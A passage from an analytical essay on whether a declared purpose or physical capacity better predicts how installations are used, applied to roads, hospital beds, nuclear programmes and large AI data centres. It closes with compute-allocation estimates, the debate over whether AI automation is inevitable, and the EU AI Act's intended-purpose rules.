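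One remedy is to study every installation of a given kind, surprising or not. Fuhrmann and Tkach did this for enrichment and reprocessing plants and found that about a third of the countries that had them built nuclear weapons. Other researchers have done it for roads and hospital beds.

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, studied the 228 American metropolitan areas that had interstate highways in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They wanted to know how much extra driving an extra lane causes, which is the number ρ in this equation:

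ln (kilometres driven) = A + ρ ln (kilometres of lane) + other features of the city

If ρ is 1, a city that adds 10% more lanes gets 10% more driving, and its roads end up as crowded as before. Comparing cities directly could give the wrong value of ρ, because governments may build roads where traffic is already growing or where the local economy is failing. Duranton and Turner therefore used three old maps to predict how many lanes each city had: a 1947 plan for the interstate network, the railways of 1898, and the routes of expeditions between 1835 and 1850. Modern highways often follow these routes, but the explorers could not have chosen theirs in response to traffic in 1990.

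Their preferred estimate of ρ was 1.03, with an error range of about 0.8 to 1.25. Simpler methods gave 0.86 and 1.00. They found no evidence that providing more buses reduced driving. This fits the same explanation, since other drivers would fill the road space left by anyone who switched to a bus.

Capacity predicted very well how much traffic new lanes would attract, but it predicted total traffic much less well. Between 1983 and 2003, the average area's interstate lanes grew by about 12% and its interstate traffic by about 105%. With ρ at 1.03, the new lanes alone would have raised traffic by only about 13%. The rest came from other changes, such as population growth, which a forecaster who counted only lanes would have missed.

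The results are less informative about what the new traffic was for. Duranton and Turner estimated that trucks accounted for 19–29% of it, extra driving by households for 9–39%, people moving to the area for 5–21%, and drivers diverted from other roads for at most 10%. Trucks made up only 13% of interstate traffic in 2003, so new lanes probably shift the mix towards freight. But the ranges are wide, and the data don't separate journeys between cities from local trips. That distinction matters because the planners' stated aims in 1947 were to link the main cities and industrial centres, serve national defence, and connect with important routes in Canada and Mexico.

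The claim about hospitals is older. In 1959 Max Shain and Milton Roemer, who studied American health services, wrote that "hospital beds that are built tend to be used". Roemer supported this in 1961 with the case of one hospital that had added many beds. The claim became known as Roemer's law, and many American states have used it to justify requiring hospitals to get permission before they expand.

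In *Do More Hospital Beds Lead to Higher Hospitalization Rates?*, Delamater, Messina and colleagues (2013) tested this question across Michigan, where residents had about 1.1 million hospital admissions in 2010. They scored each of 895 postal areas for bed availability, counting beds at every hospital within an hour's drive, giving more weight to nearer ones, and adjusting for the number of people competing for them. They controlled for age, income, education, ethnicity, insurance and travel habits. To account for differences in health, they also included as a control admissions for conditions such as heart attacks and hip fractures, which doctors treat in hospital however many beds are free.

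They then grouped the areas in 268 different ways to check whether the result depended on where they drew the boundaries. In 254 of these analyses, people in places with more available beds spent significantly more days in hospital. The other 14 found no significant link. In the 254, one standard deviation more bed availability was associated with an average of 0.21 standard deviations more hospital use. The mix of illnesses (0.29) and the proportion of Black residents (0.57) were stronger predictors.

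The 268 analyses used the same patients, so they amount to far fewer than 268 separate tests. Delamater and colleagues accept that their design can't establish cause, but still conclude that limiting beds is justified. Michigan's regulator approves beds according to forecasts of demand, so some of the link may arise because hospitals put beds where people already use them. Michigan's 26,180 licensed beds could have provided about 9.6 million days of care in 2010, but its residents used 5.3 million, or about 56%.

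Results from elsewhere are mixed. *Lower ambulatory care availability and greater hospital capacity* compared 400 German districts in 2021 and found more hospital cases where there was more hospital capacity. *Using Weighted Hospital Service Area Networks to Explore Variation in Preventable Hospitalization* found no link between how full a hospital's beds were and preventable admissions. The paper suggested that this might be partly because most earlier researchers had counted beds per person instead.

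Roads and hospital beds are weak tests of whether capacity predicts the kind of use, because a hospital bed, for example, has few uses besides treating patients. They may also fill more readily than other capacity because users pay little at the time. Most American interstates charge no toll, and insurers pay most hospital bills. Fibre owners charged their customers, and most of their capacity stood idle. When supply exceeds what people will pay for by that much, capacity does not predict even the amount of use.

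### Capability and intent in intelligence estimates

Governments have to make similar forecasts about their rivals' weapons. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer proposed that a government perceives threat as a rival's estimated capability multiplied by the rival's estimated intent, so the perceived threat is zero if either is zero. Gaddafi's Libya had plenty of intent but almost no capability, while Japan has had plenty of capability but almost no intent.

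Singer's formula multiplies capability by intent, so which one predicts better depends on which varies more among the countries compared. Countries with enrichment plants have broadly similar capabilities, so intent better predicts which of them build weapons. Among countries that already want a bomb, capability is the better predictor, as Kroenig found.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to find out which evidence governments rely on. It covers British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. In all three cases, the intelligence services judged intentions largely by counting weapons. Political leaders relied much more on their own theories and on impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, including their tone of voice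 and mood.

Yarhi-Milo thinks intelligence services count weapons partly because they are good at it. Forces are hard to hide, and the numbers look scientific. But the method can be circular. American analysts made assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions.

Yarhi-Milo did not assess whose forecasts were right, but some are easy to check. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November, the British military attaché in Berlin said that Germany would probably go to war in the autumn of 1939, when its army would be at "the peak of its efficiency". War began in September 1939. Both forecasts were based on German military readiness, but their dates were more than two years apart.

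The leaders' method also had a mixed record. Neville Chamberlain gave weight to Hitler's private assurances, with disastrous results. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped convince him that Soviet intentions had changed, and most historians would say he was right.

Some theorists advise observers to ignore statements that are easy to make, since a government with hostile plans would make them too, and to watch instead for actions that involve risk or sacrifice. This is reasonable advice for judging a declared purpose, but people also disagree about what such actions mean. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 drastically changed Carter's view of Soviet intentions, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought Soviet leaders were merely taking an opportunity.

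### Technologies left unused

Societies sometimes decline to use a technology even when it would be very valuable. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarised three cases that Jeffrey Heninger studied at the research group AI Impacts. One was geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Korzekwa estimated that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments.

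The second case was nuclear power, which many countries have banned or made much more expensive through regulation. The last was the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

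The figures are very rough. Korzekwa says that avoiding nuclear power has sometimes cost tens of billions of dollars a year, while a summary table in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives a range of $1–10 billion. Korzekwa's main doubt is about who could have collected the gains. A power company can't charge people for cleaner air, and earlier approval might not have earned a vaccine maker much more. Regulators also have little reason to take chances, because people blame them for approvals that go wrong and give them little credit for those that go well. A forecaster might have predicted all three cases by asking who would pay and who had the power to refuse.

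Of the five histories, only nuclear power involved capacity that already existed. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close power stations that were still working. This is stronger evidence against forecasting from capacity than a decision not to build, because the stations could have kept selling electricity for years.

There are many more candidates. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases, though he says many need much more analysis.

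Maas argues that we underestimate how often people hold back, because weapons that nobody built are remembered less than dangerous new ones. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. This selection problem is the opposite of the one in the five histories. But Maas chose his cases because restraint seemed to have occurred, so they can't show how common it is either. Some of them are also doubtful. For example, he counts Tokugawa Japan's gun policy as a 250-year ban, although guns never disappeared there.

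### When each predictor did better

Stated intent predicted use best where switching to another use was expensive or the declared purpose was broad. Narrow purposes were less likely to last where switching was cheap, as when bucket shops took up Western Union's spare circuits. But a low cost doesn't guarantee a change. Japan could have turned its plutonium into weapons at any time in the past few decades and has not done so. A high cost doesn't rule out a change either if the new user can afford it, as CoreWeave could at Core Scientific's bitcoin mines.

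A change of controller made the declared purpose much less reliable when the new controller wanted something different. The Germans ordered the registration of Dutch Jews eight months after invading the Netherlands. By contrast, Brazil's centrifuges moved from a secret programme to making reactor fuel after military rule ended. American fibre often changed owners but kept its basic use, because the new owners also wanted to carry data. A controller can also change its mind, as India did about CIRUS.

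Capacity tended to predict use better than stated intent where rivalry was strong. India changed its mind within weeks of China's first nuclear test. Competition among the Pentagon's suppliers had a similar effect, because each time one company limited the use of its AI, another was willing to take over the work. The French government had no competitors on its telegraph lines, so it could keep private codes off them for as long as it wished. This evidence comes from a handful of cases, though, and rivalry doesn't explain why Western Union, which had little competition, sold so much of its capacity to gamblers.

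Stated intent was a better predictor where outsiders could see what was happening. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that this obstructs arms control mainly by affecting what information states can obtain. Canada had no right to inspect CIRUS, whereas the IAEA can count the fuel rods at a declared reactor. French clerks could enforce the ban on codes because they read every telegram. Microsoft did not look at what its Israeli customer stored, and acted only after press reports. Inspected states may have a good record partly because governments that plan to cheat have a reason to refuse inspection, although Iraq accepted inspectors and still cheated.

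Time matters mostly because it allows the other conditions to change. The Dutch register served a new purpose within a year, while Amazon's broad declaration has held for twenty years. If an installation has a 5% chance each year of passing to a controller with different plans, the chance that this has not happened is 77% after five years and 36% after twenty. A forecaster should therefore give less weight to an old declaration than to a new one, unless the present controller has repeated it and has something to lose by breaking it.

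## What large AI data centres will be used for

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the three months to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Most of it went on data centres. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts their plans for the whole year at $720–740 billion and thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

Builders usually describe a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI could use 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Companies announce more capacity than they build. By spring 2026 developers had delayed or cancelled nearly half of the 12 gigawatts they had planned for that year, according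 to a Bloomberg report cited in The New Republic's *Bombs and Porn Are Bad Reasons to Build More Data Centers*. Electrical equipment was scarce, and local opposition was growing.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (the four above and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the companies that own the machines are often not the ones that use them. The table shows use in units of the H100, a common Nvidia chip.

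| AI developer | Estimated computing power in use, December 2025 | Who owns most of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100s | Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

Together the five used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million probably running worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that much of the rest ran other companies' language models or systems that choose which posts and adverts people see. Google gives about half of its machine-learning capacity to its cloud business.

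Builders describe the purpose of these sites differently to different audiences. In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI. OpenAI said that Stargate would secure American leadership in AI, create hundreds of thousands of jobs and help protect national security. At the White House launch the partners talked about curing cancer. They also hoped to build artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

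Executives talk to investors mostly about selling computing. Fitzgerald counts how often companies mention superintelligence when they report their results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google in October 2026. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, talked instead about a cloud business with a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years.

American law punishes misleading statements to investors, so Anthropic had to be careful about its stated purpose in the prospectus for its share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

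Most of these purposes are as broad as Morse's "transmission of intelligence". A building full of AI chips will almost certainly run AI, but that forecast is not very informative. It is harder to forecast how much of the capacity will go to research, paying customers or governments, and who will decide.

### What the equipment can and can't do

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, while it processes an enormous amount of text. Thousands of chips share the work and have to exchange results after every small step, so they need very fast links, and the slowest chip holds up all the others. Running a finished model, or inference, is easier to divide. One server, or a few wired together, can answer a group of users without waiting for the other servers.

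A site that can train large models can also run them, but a site that can run them can't always train them. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis in 122 days to train its model Grok. The site has about 220,000 Nvidia chips of more than one type, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that the mixture made it unsuitable for training Grok. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* attributes this to the speed of construction. Demand from Grok's users didn't fill the site either, according to Fortune (2026). In May 2026 SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, leased the whole site to Anthropic, one of xAI's main rivals, which uses it to run its own models.

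In this case the declared purpose lasted about two years. By mid-2026, a forecaster who relied on stated intent would have scored −3.00, the worst possible result. One who looked at the chips and links would have done better, because they were better suited to running models than to training them.

AI chips also trade accuracy for speed. Engineers have mostly trained models with 16-bit numbers, and they can often run a finished model with 8-bit numbers, which a chip handles about twice as fast. Weather forecasters and physicists have traditionally needed 64-bit numbers for their simulations, and an H100 chip does 64-bit calculations at less than a tenth of its 16-bit speed. A large AI data centre is therefore a poor replacement for a weather service's supercomputer, unless the scientists rewrite their programs or train a model to do the job.

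Distance from customers usually does little to limit how a data centre is used. A signal takes about 40 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometres through fibre and back, while a chatbot usually takes a second or more to write its answer. A company can therefore build a site wherever it can get power, use it for training, and later serve distant customers from it. Rules that keep medical or government data inside a country limit use more.

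Training and running models are also becoming less distinct. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, and most of the computing for this goes to running the model. Sites built to serve customers may therefore be useful for a growing share of training too.

### A one-gigawatt site

A one-gigawatt site could hold the equivalent of about 917,000 H100s, based on OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts, which held the equivalent of 1.74 million. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI implies anything from 660,000 to 1.15 million per gigawatt. Colossus 1 has a similar ratio, with roughly 300,000 H100s' worth of chips in 300 megawatts, or a million per gigawatt. The number of physical chips would be smaller, because each new generation does more work per chip. If each chip did the work of 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's main chips of 2025 roughly do, the site would hold about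 370,000.

Suppose the owner wants to train a model with 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. That is about twice the largest known training run, which was for Grok 4, according to Epoch AI, and ten times the threshold in California's law on advanced AI. The time needed is

days = 10²⁷ ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

An H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so utilisation, the share of top speed they achieve, is much lower than 100%. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% for most training. The run takes 51 days at 25% utilisation, 36 days at 35%, and 85 days at 15%.

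The same site could answer questions instead. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes roughly two operations for every parameter the model uses. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, an answer has 500 tokens, and chips run the model at 10% of their top speed, each answer takes 10¹⁴ operations, or about one second on one H100.

| What the whole site does | Assumptions | Result |
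|---|---|---|
| Trains one model | 10²⁷ operations, 25% utilisation | 51 days |
| Answers short questions | 100 billion parameters per token, 500 tokens, 10% utilisation | 78 billion answers a day |
| Answers short questions with a larger model | The same, with 1 trillion parameters | 7.8 billion answers a day |
| Completes long tasks with the larger model | The same, with 200,000 tokens per task | About 20 million tasks a day |

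These figures leave out the energy used to read the question, which can be large when a model has to work through long documents. But the second row agrees with an independent figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, a gigawatt would power 71 billion queries a day.

In the example, one training run uses the site for only 14% of a year, so the owner would need to train seven such models a year to keep it busy with training in the usual sense. Every use in the table runs on the same chips, and staff can switch between uses by loading different software, which might take hours or up to a few weeks. Companies have already moved capacity from one use to another. For example, Tech Brew (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped Sora, its video-making model, partly to free chips for other work.

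### What the computing power goes to now

Few companies publish how they divide their capacity, so outsiders mostly work from leaked figures and financial filings. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, about 10% of it on the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments, practice data and unreleased models. Two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent 12% and 23% of their research computing on final runs.

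In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and running models for users, after giving research a larger share the year before. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, according to figures Epoch AI compiled from press reports, so research took 60%. An owner who says a site is for "training frontier models" is therefore describing only about half of the computing, even if the phrase covers all research. If it covers only the final training runs, the share is probably nearer a tenth.

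The mix of uses may be shifting towards running models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But some of this work is research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. Usage data would count this work as running a model, though its purpose is to build the next one.

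The companies publish more about what customers ask for. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI researchers and the economist David Deming used software to classify messages so that no person read them. In June 2025 users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day, and 73% were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Practical advice, finding information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming made up 4%. The study covered personal accounts, so it excluded the companies that pay to build ChatGPT's models into their own products.

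In Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025, programming and mathematics accounted for 36% of conversations with its chatbot Claude, education for about 12% and science for about 7%. Companies that connected their own software to Claude used it even more for programming. They handed over a whole task in about 77% of their use, compared with about half for people chatting with Claude directly.

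The builders' grander purposes, then, account for a very small share of current messages. The New Republic's article makes the same complaint more bluntly, contrasting promises of faster science with homework cheating, fake images and military targeting, but it gives examples rather than shares of use. Message counts can also understate some uses. On the assumptions above, one long programming task uses as much computing as 400 short answers, so programming's share of the chips is probably much larger than its share of messages. As with train control on the telegraph, a use with few messages may also be worth more than all the others. Nobody has published a breakdown of computing power by what customers were trying to do.

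### Is the future of AI already written?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, think that none of these choices will matter much in the end. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They conclude that AI able to replace workers entirely is inevitable, and that people can only choose whether to speed it up or leave it to others. This is a much stronger technological determinism than Heilbroner's.

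Barnett and colleagues conclude that inventions follow quickly once the prerequisites are in place. They start with cases of simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also infer from Nvidia's sales that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

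Luke Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI to assist individuals, answered them section by section in *Technocalvinism*. He accepts that one technology makes the next possible and that many people notice at once, but he objects to the idea that people have no say in the order. He points out that the ancient Greeks built a geared device for predicting the positions of the planets, and nobody made anything as complex again until about the fourteenth century. Roman concrete had a similar gap. These examples show that inventions can arrive late or disappear for centuries, though they don't show that anybody chose this.

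The founders' second argument is convergence. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found a society that had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet had irrigation, street grids, taxes and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues think that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which separate societies will find. Drago replies that the Aztecs had wheeled toys but no carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull them, but Drago points out that people can push handcarts and that the Incas had llamas.

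The Aztecs had the idea of the wheel but didn't use it for transport, so knowing what they could build would have given a poor forecast of what they did. Chinese printers had movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg but still printed mostly from carved blocks, partly because their script needs thousands of characters.

The third and strongest argument is competition. Barnett and colleagues concede that governments have held back nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas were available instead. They think the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. For the same reason, they expect any country that refuses advanced AI to fall far behind the rest. They think a single generation of restraint on human cloning, an apparent exception, shows little because cloning would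 take decades to give anyone an advantage.

Drago says this makes the theory impossible to disprove, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up wasn't useful enough. The objection is fair to the essay as written, but its defenders could test the claim by naming a technology, the size of its advantage and a deadline in advance. The remark about cloning is a step in that direction. Drago's main counterexample, that governments subsidised solar and wind power until these could compete with coal, is weaker. Energy sources have many substitutes, so Barnett and colleagues already allow for choice there.

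Nuclear weapons are a better counterexample than Drago offers. Most of the countries that could make bomb material never built a bomb, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. Alliances and inspections account for part of this, which suggests that competition does push countries towards powerful technologies, as Dafoe argued, but that agreements between governments can weaken the push for decades. The essay's claim that barriers only cause delay may still be true over centuries, but a forecast of what a data centre will be doing in 2040 depends on how long the delay lasts.

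Mechanize's founders conclude from these arguments that full automation will win. They say a person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a company could send a thousand robots to a thousand rooms. Drago thinks tools that help people will improve faster for a time, because many more customers will buy them and give their makers feedback. But he worries that this advantage may not last, because people will stop being customers once they lose their jobs. Each side has a commercial interest in its answer. Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago's company sells tools that help people.

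Anthropic's figures partly support each of them. Companies mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, as Mechanize would predict, while people who use it directly are about evenly divided between delegating and collaborating. But a task is much smaller than a job, so a worker who delegates ten tasks a day may still be employed.

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right, their conclusion is about what people will build. A company with AI that can do any job still has to decide which jobs to give it, and with limited computing power it can't do all of them at once. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows the historian Alex Roland's version of the open-door metaphor to separate the decision to invent something from the decision to use it. Jedlička criticises forecasts of gradual human disempowerment, but the criticism also applies to Mechanize, because both extend current trends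 and leave out the opposition those trends may provoke.

### A way to forecast the use of a site

The historical cases suggest that a forecast should start by listing the uses that the installed chips, links and power supply allow without major rebuilding. For a large AI site, these include AI research and training, running models for customers, hosting cloud customers' own projects, choosing which posts and adverts people see, and other work, including some scientific simulation. Any of this may be done for governments, including their defence departments.

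Predicting how a data centre will be used also requires knowing who controls its capacity. Control may be split among the companies that own the building, own the chips, rent the chips and pay for the finished service. A long lease can give the tenant nearly all the control, so Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, overstated the point when he told Fortune that "he who controls the data center" really controls how people apply AI. But Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on machines that OpenAI can't switch to research, because OpenAI doesn't operate them.

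Forecasting how a data centre will be used also requires estimating who will pay to use it, and how much. Current spending is the best starting point, and a growing share of it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies hold 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. Epoch AI doubts that this can continue for long, because spending on AI infrastructure is already close to 1% of the world's output. If it did, forecasting the use of most individual sites would mean forecasting what these two companies will do.

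How much weight to give a declared plan depends mainly on what it would cost to abandon it. If switching leaves a site idle for a week, the owner loses about 2% of a year's rent, so any use that pays more than 2% extra for a year is worth the switch. A declared plan can easily change when switching costs this little. It deserves much more weight when the chips can do only one thing, as in a Bitcoin mine, or when a customer has signed a contract for many years. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google offer little such security. Fortune (2026) reports that they include a 90-day cancellation clause that lets SpaceX take back its chips if Grok needs them, and may also let the customers leave for a cheaper supplier.

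Suppose that the builder of a one-gigawatt site says it is for training the most advanced models, and that the tenant is a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. The second column below is based on the builder's statement, using the intent forecaster's method from the earlier examples. The third is a rough guess from current spending. The last gives the statement a weight of one quarter and current spending three quarters.

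| Use | Declared plan | Current spending | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Running models for customers | 5% | 45% | 35% |
| Cloud customers' own projects | 5% | 9% | 8% |
| Choosing posts and adverts | 5% | 3% | 3½% |
| Everything else | 5% | 3% | 3½% |

If the site were used only to run models for customers, like Colossus 1, the combined forecast would score −1.05, equal odds −1.61 and the declared plan alone −3.00. If its use were split evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI's was in 2025, the combined forecast would score −0.87 and the other two would each score −1.61. This comparison isn't an independent test, because the spending column already reflects what OpenAI and Anthropic did. It also doesn't cover which company's models the site would run, which was the surprise at Colossus 1.

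The forecaster should give the declaration less weight as it ages and when control changes hands, whether through a sale, a new lease, a merger or a government order. After a change of control, the forecast should start again from the new controller's plans and customers. For a rare but dangerous use, such as mass surveillance, the forecaster should ask separately whether any controller wants that use and whether anyone could stop it. Share of capacity is the wrong measure for such uses because a small share can be enough. On the example's assumptions, 1% of a one-gigawatt site could write about 780 million short answers a day, enough to summarise a very large number of intercepted messages.

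### Debt, ageing chips and overbuilding

Financial pressure could quickly change these forecasts. Fitzgerald calculates that the four largest spenders had about $62 billion of cash left after paying for their investments in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in. Meta has also shared the cost of two sites, in Louisiana and Texas, by taking only a 20% stake in them and agreeing to lease them from 2028 and 2029. If Meta left, the other owners would have good reason to lease to whoever paid most, regardless of what Meta had said the sites were for.

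Anthropic has promised to buy far more computing than it now uses. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) adds up seven contracts worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic can't cancel about 70%, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz counts more commitments and puts the total at about $800 billion. Anthropic's computing bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would take about 11 years to spend the $441 billion. Its customers, however, can leave whenever they like (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

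So far demand looks more solid than it did in the fibre boom, when investors mistook the capacity of UUNet's lines for traffic. Customers paid Anthropic $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. But the fibre builders were right that traffic would grow, and many of them still went bankrupt because it grew too slowly for them to repay their debts. Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% over the third quarter, which is still very fast, but the company has made commitments on the assumption that it will grow much more.

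If there were too few customers, the mix of uses would probably change first. A company that has to pay for chips whether or not it uses them loses little by giving them to its own researchers, so a glut might increase training. Prices might also fall enough for universities, small companies and governments to rent computing for projects that weren't worthwhile before, as the University of Wyoming did with fibre.

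Cheap chips would not stay useful for as long as cheap fibre did, though. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years. New chips have historically given about 30% more computing per dollar each year. If rents fell to match, a chip would earn less than half as much for the same work after three years, and about a fifth as much after six. This hasn't happened lately, because a shortage pushed rental prices up by about 30% in early 2026. But a buyer of a bankrupt company's chips in 2032 would get something much closer to scrap than the buyers of dark fibre did.

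The buildings and power connections will last longer than the chips. Google spends about 35% of its technical budget on data centres, which it expects to last seven to forty years. A thirty-year building would go through five sets of six-year chips, and the builder's declaration describes the use of the first set at most. For forecasting later uses, the site's grid connection, its cooling, its local opponents and whoever is paying for electricity by then are more useful evidence.

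## Rules that depend on a declared purpose

A builder's declaration may describe only the first few years of a data centre's life, but lawmakers still base duties on such statements. Britain, for example, taxes diesel for tractors at a much lower rate than the same fuel for cars. This is a *declared-purpose rule*, because the tax depends on what the buyer says the fuel is for. Under a *capacity-based rule*, duties depend on what a thing can do or how large it is. For example, Britain requires a special licence to drive a heavy lorry, even an empty one. Governments have tried both kinds of rule on AI.

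### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates most AI systems according to their *intended purpose*. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, sets this purpose through its instructions, technical documents and advertising. A company that advertises a chatbot to recruiters as a way to rank applicants therefore can't avoid the rules on hiring systems by writing in the manual that the chatbot isn't for hiring.

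A system is high-risk if its purpose falls within certain areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and border control, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Euronews (2025) gives the examples of analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how they built the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. A company that uses the same model to sort film reviews has none of these duties.

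Providers of high-risk systems must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour may lead to. For example, a company selling software that suggests which applicants to interview has to plan for recruiters who accept every suggestion without reading it. But this duty applies only to systems classed as high-risk, and that classification depends on the intended purpose. A company that tells customers not to mark exams with its writing assistant generally doesn't have to plan for teachers who ignore the instruction.

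Mills explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026) that customers who put a system to a high-risk use take on the provider's duties. The original company normally has to give them technical information and help, unless it clearly specified beforehand that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This makes whoever chose the new use responsible, which seems fair. But a customer such as a school can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, and the company that could may have used one sentence in its instructions to free itself from having to help. Cloud providers' terms of use contain similar sentences, but those don't transfer legal duties.

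The Act's military exemption depends more on how a system is used. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but the exemption ends if a police force later adopts an army's system.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published amendments postponing them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

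In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments did little about it, calling them "more cosmetic than real". The amendments did add some bans, which took effect sooner. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or images of child sexual abuse, since 2 December 2026.

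The high-risk duties don't apply to anyone until the end of 2027, so before then a company gains nothing under those provisions by describing a hiring tool as something else. We can't tell how far the Act will change what companies say about their products, let alone what customers do with them.

### Purpose limitation

EU data protection law has long relied on declared purposes. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not then use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this *purpose limitation*. If an organisation wants to use the data for a new purpose without consent or a specific law that allows it, it must consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, what the people concerned would have expected, how sensitive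 the data are, how the new use might affect those people, and whether safeguards such as encryption would protect them. It must also tell them about the new purpose before the new use begins.

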